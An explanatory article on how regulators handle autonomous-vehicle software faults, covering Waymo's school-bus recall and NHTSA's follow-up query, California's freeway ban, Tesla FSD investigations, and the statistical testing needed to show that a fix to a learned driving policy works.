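| October 30 | A safety committee decides to release the fix early |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs it on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 2 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

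Waymo had already repaired the vehicles by the time of the recall. It knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. The safety board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That frequency is relevant to how dangerous the behaviour was, but doesn't justify it, since a careful driver would wait for the bus.

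### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The recall addressed a 2025 fault that could cause the vehicles to pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping", according to Claims Journal's account of the filing. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. The agency has not yet found that the remedy was inadequate, and the query is meant in part to determine what caused the later incidents.

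At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The taxi queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

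The taxi had behaved correctly until it received the wrong answer, so a software change that stops cars from trying to get out of a bus's way would not have prevented this. But for a child at the kerb, the result was the same, and NHTSA's definition of an ADS for the investigation includes systems off the vehicle that contribute to its driving. Waymo also chose to let a person's one-word answer override what the car's cameras could see. If the software was unsure whether the signals were active, waiting longer would have been safer than asking a question and acting on one reply.

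How damning it is that most incidents came after the fix depends on the period that NHTSA's count covers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public documents. Suppose there were 40 incidents, 18 in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 22 afterwards.

| Period in which the 22 later incidents took place | School weeks | Incidents a week | Change from two a week |
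|---|---|---|---|
| Until the end of January 2026 | About 8 | 2.75 | Up 38% |
| Until early November 2026 | About 36 | 0.61 | Down 69% |

The same majority could therefore mean either that the problem got worse or that the fix removed more than two thirds of it but not all.

Bot Mutiny and St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, both report Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, especially if buses with cameras have kept recording. But not every violation leads to a citation, because somebody has to film or witness the car and then decide to issue one. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

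### Evidence that a decision has been corrected

If Waymo had changed only the line of code that told the car to start moving, an engineer could have checked the change by reading it. With a learned policy, the best evidence is how the car behaves, and different doubts require different tests.

Replaying the recorded incidents with the new software is an obvious first test. The fix has failed if the car still passes the bus, but a car that waits is only weak evidence that the fix works, because engineers probably used those same recordings to develop it. A better test would include encounters that the developers have never used, with the bus on a hill, half hidden by a lorry, or approached from a side street as in Atlanta.

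Engineers can use Waymo's explanation to design a more precise test. In simulation, they can force the software to conclude that the car is blocking the bus and check whether the car stays put. If it does, the new ranking works even when the prediction is wrong. If the car waits only because the new software rarely makes that wrong prediction, the fault remains and could return with the next change to the predictions.

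The fix may also have side effects. A car that never moves while a school bus's stop arm is out will be stuck if the arm jams, and may block an ambulance. Testers should therefore include situations in which the car should move.

Road data are the most convincing evidence, provided they include the number of encounters as well as violations. In its information request, NHTSA asks how many times each vehicle has met a stopped school bus. If each of the 2,895 vehicles meets one a week in term time, the fleet will reach 30,000 encounters in a little over ten weeks. If no vehicle passes a bus illegally in that time, the company can say with 95% confidence that illegal passes happen in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Companies can measure common driving decisions like this one within months, whereas comparing deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles.

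This works only if the company detects nearly every violation. If it relied on citations, and one violation in ten led to a citation, it would need 300,000 encounters without a citation to support the same claim. That would take 104 school weeks, or nearly three school years. Software that recognises buses could find violations much faster, but if the driving software and the counting software share a detector, any bus the car fails to recognise will also be missing from the count. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check.

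Even good evidence applies to only one version of the software. An update meant to improve something else introduced the original fault, so a company would have to repeat at least the simulated tests for every release.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, and the company recalled its software. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in June and noted that the remedy was still in development and that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

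On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered an area closed for construction and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Two recalls followed within days, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control, where a person such as a police officer directs traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Carscoops reported at the end of November that one of them still had no fix. The recall over closed lanes is awkward for Waymo because it had already issued one over construction zones that spring. It isn't clear from the public facts whether the spring remedy failed or the November closure exposed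 a different fault.

The ban restricts where the system may drive, and the April rules expressly provide for such restrictions. When Cruise's taxis kept blocking streets in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily halved its fleet. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car.

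A restriction in California protects people before anyone knows what went wrong with the cars. It also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies before the restriction is lifted. After a federal recall, the company installs its remedy, and NHTSA has to open a query if it doubts that the remedy works. California's arrangement seems safer for learned decisions, whose causes may stay uncertain, but people may lose a good service for weeks because of a fault that engineers fixed in a day.

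### Tesla's traffic violations

In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Engineers had built this in as a feature, so Tesla could easily correct it by switching it off. In 2023 the company recalled about 363,000 cars over a wider set of behaviours, such as going straight on from a turn-only lane, and again issued new software as the remedy.

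Traffic violations are harder to remove when they come from an end-to-end model. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and driving against traffic. *California driverless vehicles traffic tickets* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that the evaluation was still under way when California announced its new rules in April 2026. Opening an investigation means that NHTSA considers the reports worth examining, not that it has found the software defective.

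FSD (Supervised) also has a human driver, who is responsible for stopping at the light. Investigators therefore have to consider both the software's decision and the driver's, including whether the driver had enough time to notice the mistake and brake. If the car enters a junction half a second after the light turns red, the driver may have had no realistic chance to stop the car.

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), dated October 9, opens a review of the petition, covering an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the document lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA will use the review only to decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. The review is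 separate from NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab's certification.

This may be the easiest allegation in these cases to check. Tesla could compare each taxi's recorded speed and position with the location and hours of every school zone it has driven through, without knowing why the model set that speed. Engineers would then have the harder task of finding out whether the cars missed the signs, had the wrong hours on their maps, or had learned from people who speed past schools.

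### A defect procedure made for parts

All these investigations use a procedure that Congress created for vehicles with faulty parts. Federal law's definition of a defect includes defects in a vehicle's performance, and NHTSA treats driving software as equipment. Investigators look for a pattern of failures. In a 1975 case about cracking wheels on General Motors pickups, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number of its kind fail in normal use. If NHTSA finds a pattern that creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and remedy the fault.

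Some software faults fit this procedure well because both the defect and the repair are specific. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider after a diagnostic function wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's position, which shut down the automated driving system. The company found the faulty code and corrected it on three vehicles.

Waymo's recall report for its school bus fault shows how poorly a driving decision can fit the recall form. The part number is "N/A", and the estimated share of equipment with the defect is 100%, since every car ran the same software. Waymo has no dealers to carry out repairs, and it owns all the vehicles, so the rules on notifying owners did not require it to notify anyone else. The Austin school district, whose pupils had been at risk, had no right to a recall notice. Waymo left the space for the cause blank,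 although it explained the fault elsewhere in the report.

The form also requires little evidence that the remedy works. Waymo reports "successful validation" of its fix but doesn't describe the tests, the number of simulated buses or the results. An engineer can learn a lot about what has changed in a new wheel from a part number and a drawing, but very little about a change to a learned policy from a version number without test results. NHTSA does require a description of the remedy, and told Waymo to amend its recall report on flooded roads because it lacked one. But a company can meet that requirement by describing what the software should now do, without proving that the software does it.

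Looking for a pattern also works poorly for decisions that are rare and severe. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks, and investigators could wait years for three. They didn't have to wait in Cruise's case because the logs showed a specific fault that could cause the same response again. If an end-to-end model had pulled over for reasons nobody could identify, it would have been much harder to argue from one event that the whole fleet was defective.

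The procedure still has strengths. A recall reaches every vehicle at once, and NHTSA can require one without first explaining the network. The procedure also produces something close to a judgement of the driving. Waymo concedes in its report that its vehicles went ahead "when it was not appropriate to do so", and it had to publish this even though no one was hurt. A lawsuit over one near miss would probably never have produced such an admission, since the child would have had no injury to claim for.

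But the judgement applies to a type of behaviour. NHTSA doesn't rule on whether the taxi in Atlanta should have waited two seconds longer or whether the remote assistant in Michigan was careless. A parent who wants to know why a taxi drove past her daughter's bus may find a general explanation in the recall report, but the procedure doesn't require the company to tell her whether the explanation applies to that incident.
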